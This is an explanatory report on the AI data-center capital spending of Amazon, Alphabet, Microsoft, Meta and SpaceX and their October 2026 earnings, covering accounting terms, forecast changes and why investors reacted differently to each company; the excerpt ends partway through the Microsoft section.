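# Big Tech's AI capital spending and the earnings reports of October 2026

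## What is AI capital spending, and how does it show up in a company's accounts?

In October 2026, five American technology companies published their results for July to September. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, reported on 20 October. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed on 21 October, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet on 28 October, and Amazon on 29 October. All five are building data centers for artificial intelligence, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put their combined spending plans for the year at up to $828 billion. Technology shares fell sharply in the days before and after the US midterm elections of 3 November, and press reports attributed at least part of the fall to that spending.

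### What the companies are buying

Capital spending (also called capital expenditure, or capex) is money that a business spends on assets that will last for years. For a bakery, that includes the oven but not the flour. For these companies, the assets are mainly data centers, which are large buildings full of computers, and the chips and networking equipment inside them. Alphabet's finance chief has said that the company spends capital on AI chips of its own design (TPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, networking equipment, and data centers, most of which it builds and some of which it leases. Each site also needs a large electricity supply and a cooling system, because the chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat.

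The mix of assets matters because a building can stand for decades, while a server is usually out of date within five or six years. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter and added 24 data centers. About three quarters of the money went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to the Chinese business reporter 陆 in *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). A year earlier the share was half, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

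Some of the spending has little to do with AI. The Associated Press reporter D'Innocenzio (2026) noted in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 is largely for AI data centers but also covers robots and satellites. SpaceX needs equipment for its rockets and its Starlink internet service. Counting all five companies' capital spending as AI spending therefore gives a total that is somewhat too high.

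AI needs so much equipment because its models require much more computing than an ordinary website, which mostly looks up stored pages. A large language model calculates each answer afresh, one word fragment (a "token") at a time, using billions of numbers learned in training for each token. Training can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the network between them is also a large expense.

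Use is also growing fast. Amazon (2026) reported that tokens passing through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, had grown nearly 17-fold in a year. Tokens measure the work done by the chips. Income has grown far more slowly, with sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division that includes Bedrock and much else, up 39%. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who told analysts on 28 October that demand still exceeded supply. Hood has an interest in saying so, but a data center takes a year or more to build, and a company that waits for demand to arrive before building will be short of capacity when it does.

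### The terms in the accounts

A purchase of servers appears in two places in a company's accounts, and most confusion about AI spending comes from reading only one of them.

The first is the cash flow statement. Operating cash flow is the cash a business receives from customers in a period, minus the cash it spends on wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to cover the shortfall by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

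The second is the income statement, which shows profit. Accountants spread the price of a server over its useful life, the number of years the company assumes it will use the server, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the year the company pays. The amount subtracted each year is called depreciation. Companies report more than one measure of profit, and the most relevant to AI spending is operating income, the profit from the business itself before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments. Net income is what remains after all of those, so it can change for reasons unrelated to the business. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the quarter, but its net income fell 24%, largely because it lost $8.7 billion on shares it holds in other companies, after gaining $10.7 billion on them a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

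A finance lease is a long lease that the accounts treat much like a purchase with borrowed money. The equipment goes onto the company's books along with a matching debt, which the company pays off in installments. The companies' capital spending figures are not strictly comparable. Meta counts the installments (the "principal payments") as capital spending, and they are part of the $34.9 billion for the quarter reported in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Microsoft's $45.2 billion also includes finance leases, as well as equipment it has received but not yet paid for, so the figure differs from the cash Microsoft paid out in the quarter. When Amazon calculates its free cash flow, it first reduces its purchases by the money it received from equipment sales and incentives.

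Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own spending, revenue or profit, often given as a range. Backlog is contracted revenue for products or services the company has not yet delivered. Microsoft reports it as "commercial remaining performance obligation" in its *FY27 Q1* release, where it stood at $677 billion, up 73% in a year. A backlog is good evidence that capacity still under construction has buyers, provided they can pay when the time comes.

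### A worked example

Suppose a company has operating cash flow of $50 billion a year. At the start of the year, it pays $60 billion in cash for servers, which it assumes will last six years. Suppose also that it owns no other equipment, pays no tax or interest, and collects from its customers immediately, so its profit before depreciation is also $50 billion.

Free cash flow for the year is $50 billion of operating cash flow minus $60 billion of capital spending, or minus $10 billion. Depreciation spreads the $60 billion over six years, at $10 billion a year, so the company reports a $40 billion profit in the same year that its free cash flow is negative.

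If the company never buys another server, free cash flow rises to $50 billion in each of the next five years, while profit stays at $40 billion. Over the six years, both total $240 billion, because they count the same server cost at different times.

AI companies, however, do not buy once and stop. If this one spends $60 billion every year, each new batch of servers adds another $10 billion to the yearly charge:

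| Year | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$10 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 | −$10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 | −$10 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| 4 | −$10 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 | −$10 billion | $50 billion | $0 |
| 6 | −$10 billion | $60 billion | −$10 billion |

Depreciation catches up with spending only in the sixth year, and profit then equals free cash flow.

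The table is deliberately pessimistic: it assumes the later servers bring in no new business, so operating cash flow stays at $50 billion. If each batch after the first added $10 billion a year to operating cash flow, profit would stay at $40 billion, and free cash flow would climb from minus $10 billion to $40 billion by the sixth year. Heavy spending therefore need not end in losses, but profit in the early years is a poor guide to whether the spending will pay off.

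The same business can report different results depending on the useful life it assumes for its equipment and whether it leases or buys. If the company assumed four years for its first batch, depreciation would be $15 billion a year and first-year profit $35 billion, with the same cash going out. If it took the first batch on a finance lease at $10 billion a year for six years, ignoring interest, profit would still be $40 billion. First-year free cash flow under the lease would be $40 billion if the company subtracts lease installments, as Meta does, and $50 billion if it does not. With an outright purchase, it would be minus $10 billion.

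The example leaves out a further delay. Depreciation begins when an asset is ready for use, so a half-finished building uses up cash but adds no depreciation until it opens.

The October reports show the same pattern. Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment in the quarter and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Its purchases were about six times the depreciation it charged against profit. Amazon reported an operating margin (operating income as a share of sales) of 13.9%, its highest ever. Over the twelve months to September, its operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, which implies net purchases of property and equipment of about $211 billion.

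A single quarter's free cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, and the largest reason was capital spending, which had more than doubled in a year. But Rijo found that another $17.4 billion of cash had gone into items such as inventory, tax payments and bills that customers had yet to pay. Without those items, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8.4 billion. Some of them can reverse in a later quarter, but payments for servers cannot.

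### How an earnings season works

Large, publicly traded American companies report their results every three months, most of them within the same few weeks, which investors call earnings season. July to September 2026 is the third quarter for most companies, but Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so Microsoft calls those months the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

A company usually publishes a written release after the New York stock market closes at 4 p.m. and soon after holds a conference call with analysts, who study the company for banks and research firms. Alphabet scheduled its October call for 4:30 p.m. and Microsoft for 5:30 p.m. on the same Wednesday, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Calls tend to open with a legal warning, such as the statement on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that actual results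 "could differ materially" from the forecasts. Executives then present the quarter's results and take questions.

The call can matter more than the release, because companies often give guidance only on the call. Microsoft left its outlook out of its written release, and Hood gave the capital spending forecast on the call. SpaceX's release contained no full-year spending forecast (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Shares keep trading through the evening, so a price can move once on the release and again on the call. Reported after-hours moves depend on when the reporter checked the price. Microsoft's gain on 28 October was a little over 2% in one account, 2.9% in another and about 4% in a third.

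Investors judge the results against the consensus estimate. Before each report, analysts publish forecasts of the company's revenue, earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) and often its capital spending. Data firms such as LSEG, Bloomberg and Visible Alpha average these forecasts to produce a consensus. Each firm follows a somewhat different set of analysts, so there can be more than one consensus, and all of them can be wrong. Early in 2026, the average forecast for Alphabet's capital spending that year was $115.3 billion according to LSEG and $119.5 billion according to Bloomberg. Both were about a third below the $175 billion to $185 billion that Alphabet then announced it planned to spend (IEEE ComSoc, *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars*, 2026).

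A company can exceed analysts' consensus forecast on one measure and fall short on another, and for capital spending it isn't obvious which is better. Microsoft's revenue was $92.3 billion, above the expected $90.7 billion, while its capital spending was below the expected $50.7 billion. The lower spending left Microsoft with more cash, but Hood attributed the figure partly to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, and late capacity delays sales.

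A share can fall on good results because its price before the report already reflects what buyers expect. A strong quarter raises the price only if it beats those expectations. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled, but its total revenue and earnings came in below the consensus, and its search business grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. The shares fell almost 13% the next day. Guidance can have the same effect. Amazon had its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years, but it missed the estimates for the quarter and forecast a holiday-season operating profit below what analysts expected. Its shares dropped about 7% that evening.

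Three of the five companies reported more revenue than analysts expected. Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion, about $1.2 billion above the consensus, and SpaceX beat its consensus by more relative to its size.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Revenue, July to September | Consensus for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | SpaceX | $14.6 billion | Beat ($12.9 billion) |
| 21 October | Meta | $64.6 billion | Beat ($63.4 billion) |
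| 28 October | Alphabet | $127.6 billion | Missed |
| 28 October | Microsoft | $92.3 billion | Beat ($90.7 billion) |
| 29 October | Amazon | $201.9 billion | Missed |

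## How much did the companies spend, and which forecasts changed?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had about $210 billion in combined capital spending from July to September 2026, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for 2026 hardly changed, though. In October, Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion and left the upper end unchanged. Alphabet and Amazon kept their 2026 forecasts and said they would spend more in 2027. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion.

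### The forecasts for 2026

*Follow the CAPEX*, by the investor and blogger Fitzgerald (2026), compares the companies' forecasts at three points in the year. It dates the earliest forecasts to January, but only Meta gave its forecast that month. Alphabet followed on 4 February and Amazon on 5 February, according to *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026).

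| Forecast as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | about $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $630–660 billion |
| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

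Nearly all of the year's increase came before October. The midpoint of the combined forecast range rose by almost $90 billion between the start of the year and July, then fell by $2.5 billion. Meta's change was also small. By late October a company has only one quarter left to forecast, so its range would likely narrow even if its plans had not changed.

The table omits Microsoft's highest forecast. On its April call, Microsoft (2026) said it expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar year 2026. About $25 billion of that was due to higher component prices, not extra computing. If Fitzgerald's estimate of $140 billion for the start of the year was about right, higher prices explain about half of the rise.

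The drop from $190 billion to $175 billion came from an accounting change. On the July call, Microsoft (2026) extended the assumed useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. Under American accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. The same contract can therefore become an operating lease, which is accounted for more like rent and, unlike a finance lease, does not count toward Microsoft's capital spending. Hood said the company's investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged.

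In October, Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending to $170 billion. Some contracts for computing capacity from outside suppliers had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. The delay moves spending from one year to the next, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft wants less equipment.

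Microsoft's October forecast is $20 billion lower than its April forecast, and $15 billion of the difference comes from the lease change. With that $15 billion added back, the four companies' October forecasts total $735 billion to $755 billion, about $100 billion more than at the start of the year.

Microsoft's $170 billion forecast appears to cover calendar 2026 rather than its fiscal year, which ends in June. Some reports of the October call mention only the "full year", but Microsoft gave the forecast for calendar 2026 in April and July, and the quarterly figures fit that period. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion from January to March, $41 billion from April to June and $45.2 billion from July to September, a total of $118.1 billion. Hood expected more than $50 billion for October to December, according to *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元* from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体.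 That would bring the total for the year to at least $168 billion.

Microsoft's $170 billion forecast must be for the calendar year, like those of the other three companies. If it covered fiscal 2027, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027, less than $75 billion would remain for January to June 2027. That is hardly more than the $72.9 billion Microsoft spent in the same months of 2026, yet Hood said on the same call that spending growth would accelerate in the first half of 2027.

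### Spending from July to September

The quarterly figures below come from the companies' reports and from Fitzgerald. The earlier figures for Amazon and Alphabet are calculated from the growth rates he gives.

| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36 billion | $55 billion | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $45 billion | $51.4 billion | +114% |
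| Microsoft | $35 billion | $41 billion | $45.2 billion | +30% |
| Meta | $19 billion | $31 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Total | $114 billion | $172 billion | $210.2 billion | +84% |

Amazon and Microsoft spent almost the same amount a year earlier, but Amazon now spends about 74% more than Microsoft. Amazon also accounts for well over half of the four companies' increase in spending since the previous quarter.

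Amazon's capital spending pays for data centers and for its other businesses, including its warehouses and delivery network. Fitzgerald says AWS spent $51.1 billion in the quarter, which he calls over 73% of Amazon's total. But $51.1 billion is only 65% of Amazon's $78.7 billion total, so at least one of his numbers is wrong. Either way, AWS accounted for between about two thirds and three quarters of the spending.

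Alphabet told analysts that the vast majority of its spending was on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which Alphabet assigns useful lives of seven to 40 years.

Microsoft's capital spending, including finance leases and unpaid deliveries, rose 30% in a year to $45.2 billion, a slower increase than the other companies reported. The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) put the earlier figure at $34.9 billion. Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment more than doubled to $39.4 billion, as 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reported, which is about as fast as spending grew at Alphabet and Amazon. Cash payments must therefore have been below $20 billion a year earlier, so leases and unpaid deliveries fell from at least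 $15 billion to less than $6 billion.

Microsoft also spent about $5 billion less than it had planned. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, noted that the company had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter. That forecast already allowed for the change in leases, so the change does not explain the shortfall. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by roughly the same amount, which suggests that it does not expect to make up the difference before January.

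Meta's capital spending rose to $34.9 billion, from $31 billion in the previous quarter and $19.4 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

### What the forecasts imply for the fourth quarter

A company's expected spending from October to December is its forecast for the year minus what it has already spent. The calculation is straightforward for three of the four companies.

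| Company | Spent January–September | Forecast for 2026 | Left for October–December | Change from July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $132.0 billion | $195–205 billion | $63–73 billion | +23% to +42% |
| Microsoft | $118.1 billion | about $170 billion | about $52 billion | about +15% |
| Meta | $85.8 billion | $135–145 billion | $49–59 billion | +41% to +70% |

The three companies together spent about $131 billion from July to September. Their forecasts imply that they will spend $164 billion to $184 billion in the last three months of the year, an increase of at least 25%. Spending can therefore grow very fast even if a company's forecast for 2026 is unchanged. To reach even the low end of its new range, Meta would have to spend about $14 billion more from October to December than it did in the previous three months.

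These are large increases, and the companies could miss them. Microsoft spent less than it forecast this quarter, but a year earlier it spent $34.9 billion after forecasting $30 billion. Equipment and leased capacity arrive in large batches, so a delay of a few weeks can move billions of dollars of spending into the next year. The lower ends of the ranges for Alphabet and Meta seem to be the safer estimates.

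In April, the UBS analyst Karl Keirstead calculated that Microsoft's $190 billion forecast implied about $120 billion of capital spending from July to December. The current forecast implies about $97 billion, and the lease change again accounts for most of the difference.

Amazon does not fit the table because its quarterly spending can't be meaningfully subtracted from its forecast. The $220 billion forecast is for cash capital spending, while Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion figure for the quarter includes finance leases.

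Amazon's cash spending allows a rough check of its $220 billion forecast for calendar year 2026. Its net purchases of property and equipment came to about $211 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, a period that includes the last quarter of 2025 but not the last quarter of 2026. If Amazon measures its forecast in the same way, the forecast implies that it will spend only about $9 billion more in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

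That is a surprisingly small increase for a company whose spending has more than doubled. For Amazon to spend as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as Fitzgerald reports for the third, it would need to have spent about $70 billion in the last quarter of 2025, nearly twice its total for the quarter before. Amazon may expect its cash spending to fall in the fourth quarter, finance leases may have made up a large part of the $78.7 billion, or the forecast of "approximately" $220 billion may be too low. The published figures do not settle the question, but a final total somewhat above $220 billion would not be very surprising.

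### What counts as capital spending

The four headline figures are not quite comparable, mainly because they treat leases differently. Suppose each company signed a 15-year finance lease on a data center worth $3 billion. Microsoft would count the full $3 billion in the quarter the lease begins. Meta would count only the installments as it pays them, which would average about $50 million a quarter, ignoring interest. Alphabet's headline figure matches its cash purchases of property and equipment, so it would exclude the lease. Amazon's forecast would also exclude the lease, but Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon would include it.

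Microsoft's way of counting finance leases makes its quarterly figures vary more, as the company told analysts on its April call. Finance leases came to $4.7 billion from January to March and $5.6 billion from April to June, about a seventh of its capital spending in each quarter. Since July, more of Microsoft's new data center leases have fallen outside the capital spending figure, which makes its spending look somewhat lower compared with earlier years.

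Joint ventures create another gap between a company's own capital spending and the total spent on data centers for its use. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It has committed to pay the same share of the cost, about $8 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready, from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. The remaining $33 billion or so is not part of Meta's own capital spending.

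Microsoft's $15 billion lease adjustment is about 2% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, so it barely affects the total. But it is three times as large as the largest change any company made to its forecast in October, so small revisions deserve little weight until their causes are known.

### The $828 billion total

The widely reported total of $828 billion includes SpaceX, which owns xAI, as well as the four hyperscalers. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated it by adding $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX.

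The companies' forecasts total up to $828 billion, counting the upper end wherever a company gave a range. With the lower ends for Alphabet and Meta, and SpaceX still at its maximum, the total would be $808 billion. Giving the $828 billion figure without "up to" therefore overstates the forecasts.

The total includes spending on things other than AI, such as SpaceX's rockets, Amazon's warehouses, and data center equipment that runs ordinary websites, databases and office software. Microsoft said in July that its customers were increasingly building products that use both AI and non-AI infrastructure, so even Microsoft could not divide all of its servers neatly between the two.

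The total also omits companies that do belong in it. Oracle, a database company with a growing cloud business, is building large data centers for AI but is not included. Neither are the smaller firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. Adding those firms would count some chips twice, once when the firm buys them and again when a hyperscaler rents them. Microsoft's forecast fell when outside capacity was late, so at least some rented capacity counts toward its capital spending.

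Other totals are lower, mainly because they cover different companies. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives $720 billion to $740 billion for the four hyperscalers alone. Adding SpaceX's $88 billion to the upper figure gives the $828 billion total.

Gerut reported that spending on technology infrastructure was expected to reach $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025, citing Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' forecasts. Gerut did not list the companies covered. The $790 billion is at least $50 billion above the hyperscalers' own guidance. The difference is more likely to come from additional companies than from analysts expecting the hyperscalers to exceed their guidance, because the average forecast for Meta was about $140 billion, the middle of Meta's range.

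The four-company range is the best of these figures for most purposes, because it is based on the companies' own guidance, covers the same companies throughout the year and does not depend on how much of SpaceX's budget goes to rockets.

### Spending in 2027

Three of the four hyperscalers said spending would keep growing in 2027 but did not give a total. Alphabet repeated its earlier guidance that it expected capital spending to "increase significantly". Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and linked the plan to its belief that AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

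Hood's statement covered only January to June 2027. 钛媒体 reported that she expected spending to grow faster in those months because of processors, including the higher cost of memory and storage, and because of outside capacity that suppliers would deliver late. Some of the increase in Microsoft's 2027 spending will therefore be spending it had planned for 2026, and some will come from higher prices.

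Outside forecasts for 2027 range from $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four hyperscalers "seems likely". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Evercore and Bank of America also expect $1 trillion, but for AI-related capital spending in general. The article he links for those forecasts dates from 30 April, before the July guidance. Visible Alpha expects an unspecified group of companies to spend $1.2 trillion, up from the $790 billion it expects them to spend in 2026.

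To spend $1 trillion in 2027, the four hyperscalers would need to average only 19% more than their pace of July to September 2026, which was about $840 billion a year. The guidance for the fourth quarter suggests that most of that increase could come before 2027 begins. If Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend what their forecasts imply and Amazon repeats its third quarter, the four will spend $243 billion to $263 billion from October to December. Keeping that pace throughout 2027 would bring the year's total to between $970 billion and $1.05 trillion.

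This calculation is least reliable for Amazon, because the company's forecast may imply lower spending in the fourth quarter. Delays at the other three companies would matter less, because late equipment would add to spending in 2027.

Visible Alpha's $1.2 trillion forecast implies a rise of about 52% from 2026, when spending nearly doubled. Growth would be clearly slower in percentage terms, but the dollar increase would be slightly larger, at about $410 billion compared with $386 billion in 2026. The companies would have to find the chips, electricity and cash for that increase.

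All of these forecasts date from 30 October or earlier, and the companies can still change their plans. Hood told analysts in July that processors have relatively short lead times and make up the largest part of Microsoft's spending, so the company could slow its purchases if demand weakened. Buildings already under construction are harder to stop, although she said Microsoft could change the timing of many of them too.

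## What did each company report, and why did investors treat them differently?

The four hyperscalers increased their revenue by between 12% and 26% from July to September 2026, and all were spending heavily on AI, but their shares moved very differently. Microsoft's shares rose on the evening it reported, Meta's rose and then fell, Amazon's dropped about 7%, and Alphabet's had the worst day in their history. Disappointing results explain this pattern better than the spending, which headlines often blamed, though heavy spending probably made shares fall further when results disappointed.

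### SpaceX and Meta

SpaceX reported first, on 20 October. Its revenue of $14.6 billion beat the consensus by 13%, the widest margin of the five companies, and it made its first operating profit since going public. SpaceX is the least useful of the five for judging how investors see AI spending, because AI is only one of its businesses.

Meta reported the next day. Its revenue, almost all of it from advertising, rose 26% to $64.6 billion and beat the consensus. Its operating income fell 37%, and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Most of the decline came from a charge for settling a lawsuit with a group of state attorneys general over the safety of young people on its services, rather than from AI spending. Gerut reported that operating income would have been $22.9 billion without the charge. The last column below excludes the charge.

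| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | July–September 2026 without the legal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs and expenses | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | $41.7 billion |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

The settlement accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points that Meta's margin lost. The other five come from ordinary costs, which rose 36% while revenue rose 26%. AI is likely the main reason, since Meta's capital spending grew 80% in a year and depreciation follows spending with a delay. But ordinary costs also include wages and other expenses, so five points is only a rough estimate of what AI cost the company.

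Net income is an even less useful measure. It more than tripled, from $2.7 billion to $9.9 billion, because Meta had recorded $19 billion of income tax a year earlier, 87% of its pre-tax profit. Depending on the measure, Meta's profit fell by a third or more than tripled, and neither change is much evidence about AI.

Meta's shares rose more than 5% that evening. Besides beating revenue expectations, the company forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, with a midpoint above the $73.75 billion analysts expected. A week earlier it had released Muse Wonder, its first model meant to compete with the best from other developers.

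Meta's gain did not last. A week later, Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, attributed a fall in Meta's shares to its spending forecast of up to $145 billion and its negative free cash flow. The first reason is weak, because $145 billion had been the upper end of Meta's range since July. The negative cash flow was new, but Gerut had already reported it on the evening of the results, along with the 5% gain. By the time Herrera wrote, investors also knew that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, a penalty that Meta plans to appeal. It is hard to attribute the fall to any one of these.

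### Alphabet

Alphabet's revenue rose 25% to $127.6 billion, slightly faster than the 24% growth its chief executive had reported for the previous quarter (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Revenue was still 0.3% below the analyst consensus of $127.97 billion reported by Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, and 0.5% below the $128.22 billion reported by Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*.

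Profit fell further short of expectations. Operating income was $40.6 billion, 6% below the $43.2 billion that analysts expected. Earnings were $2.12 a share. Without losses of 55 cents a share on Alphabet's holdings in other companies, they would have been $2.67, still below the expected $3.02. Wheatley noted that Alphabet had not missed on both revenue and earnings in almost four years.

Growth sped up in Alphabet's cloud business and slowed in advertising, its other main business. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion, compared with 82% growth in the previous quarter, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. Search revenue growth slowed to 12%, from 17% in the previous quarter and 19% in the one before. YouTube's advertising growth slowed from 13% to 9%.

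Search brings in half of Alphabet's revenue and the cloud about a quarter, so search has more effect on the total. Analysts had expected search to grow 15%, and its revenue fell roughly $1.7 billion short of that. This shortfall is about three or four times the company's total revenue miss, so other businesses, most likely the cloud, did better than expected and offset much of it.

Alphabet's shares fell about 10% that evening and closed on 29 October down 12.6% at $283.82 (Lichtenberg, *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, 2026). The fall erased about $482 billion of market value and exceeded the company's previous largest one-day drop, 11.6% in March 2020. The decline was specific to Alphabet, as four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day (Fortune, *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years*, 2026).

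A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so a small change in the expected growth of a company's most profitable business can matter far more than one quarter's shortfall. This could help explain why a company that missed revenue expectations by about half a billion dollars lost $482 billion in market value.

Bank of America analyst Justin Post cut his target price for Alphabet from $430 to $380 after the report. He sets the target by multiplying his estimate of Alphabet's 2027 earnings per share by a price-to-earnings multiple, which he lowered from 27 to 24. Dividing the target prices by the multiples gives estimated earnings of about $15.90 a share before the report and $15.80 after it, so nearly all of the cut came from the lower multiple. Post attributed the cut to the slowdown in "high-margin search growth". Since his 2027 estimate barely changed, this suggests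 that his doubts were mainly about later years.

The bank estimated that the market was valuing Google's search business at only about 10 times earnings, compared with an average of 18.7 for the S&P 500. That estimate depends on how much of Alphabet's value the bank assigns to the cloud business and AI chip sales, so it could easily be off by a lot. Post also kept his recommendation to buy the shares.

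### How AI answers can reduce search advertising

Google earns money from search mainly when people click on ads. Someone looking for running shoes sees several ads among the links on an ordinary results page, and may search two or three more times before choosing a pair. Each search gives Google another chance to show ads.

Google now also answers many questions itself. AI Overviews are summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a conversational version of the search engine. A written answer may leave users no reason to click on anything. A conversation can also replace several separate searches, and Google may place fewer ads in it.

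Suppose 1,000 Google searches produce 50 ad clicks. A year later people make 1,150 searches, but 350 of them lead to AI answers, which produce half as many ad clicks per search. The 800 ordinary searches produce 40 clicks and the AI answers about 9, for a total of 49. That is slightly fewer than before, even though searches have risen by 15%. If the AI answers produced as many clicks per search as ordinary searches, the total would be about 57.

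The actual figures are less dramatic but show the same pattern. Pichai told analysts that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but growth in ad clicks slowed. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks grew 8% in the quarter and 11% over the first nine months of the year, which implies growth of 12% or 13% in the first half. Advertisers also paid 4% more per click, and the increases in clicks and price together account almost exactly for the 12% growth in search revenue.

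Displacement by AI answers would produce this result, but so would other changes. The additional searches may be ones that advertisers have little interest in, such as questions about homework or history. The count may also include follow-up questions in AI Mode that people would not have typed into an ordinary search box.

The evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks in general is better. Lichtenberg cites a July 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in about 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. The study measured clicks to websites, so it doesn't show how many advertising clicks Google lost.

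Management acknowledged that lower income from AI Mode was one reason for the slowdown, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026). Bank of America's analysts understood Google to mean that the shift toward AI Overviews was a small drag. They thought the drag was probably larger outside the United States, where Google had only begun to add ads to the summaries. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said the company was now showing ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode to more users, and worldwide for the first time.

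Reported search growth fell by five percentage points from one quarter to the next. The bank's estimates suggest that exchange rates explain about two of those points, since growth fell by three without currency movements. The bank attributed most of the remaining three to a harder comparison, because search had grown faster in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, which raised the base by about two points. That leaves roughly one point for AI answers and everything else.

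The breakdown explains why search growth slowed, but not why it was lower than analysts expected. Analysts already knew how fast search had grown a year earlier and could follow exchange rates daily, so their 15% forecast should have allowed for both. Most of the three-point miss must therefore have come from something they did not foresee, possibly AI answers, competition from chatbots or weaker demand from advertisers.

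Alphabet may recover some of the lost growth by adding ads if the problem is that Google has too few in its own AI answers, but more ads will not help if people are taking their questions to ChatGPT or Claude. The rapid growth in searches is some evidence that too few ads are the problem, though one quarter is not enough to be sure. The fall in the shares suggests that many investors did not want to wait. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Huamani that "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating".

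### Microsoft

Microsoft reported on the same evening as Alphabet and beat expectations on nearly every important measure. Its revenue rose 19% to $92.3 billion and operating income rose 21% to $45.9 billion. Net income rose 32%, but much of that came from its stake in OpenAI, which had reduced net income by $3.1 billion a year earlier. Microsoft said the increase was 18% excluding that effect.

The most closely watched figure was the growth of Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft rents out computing power. Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, the first time Microsoft had given the quarterly figure in dollars. Analysts had expected growth of 44.8%, and Azure had grown 43% in the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网.

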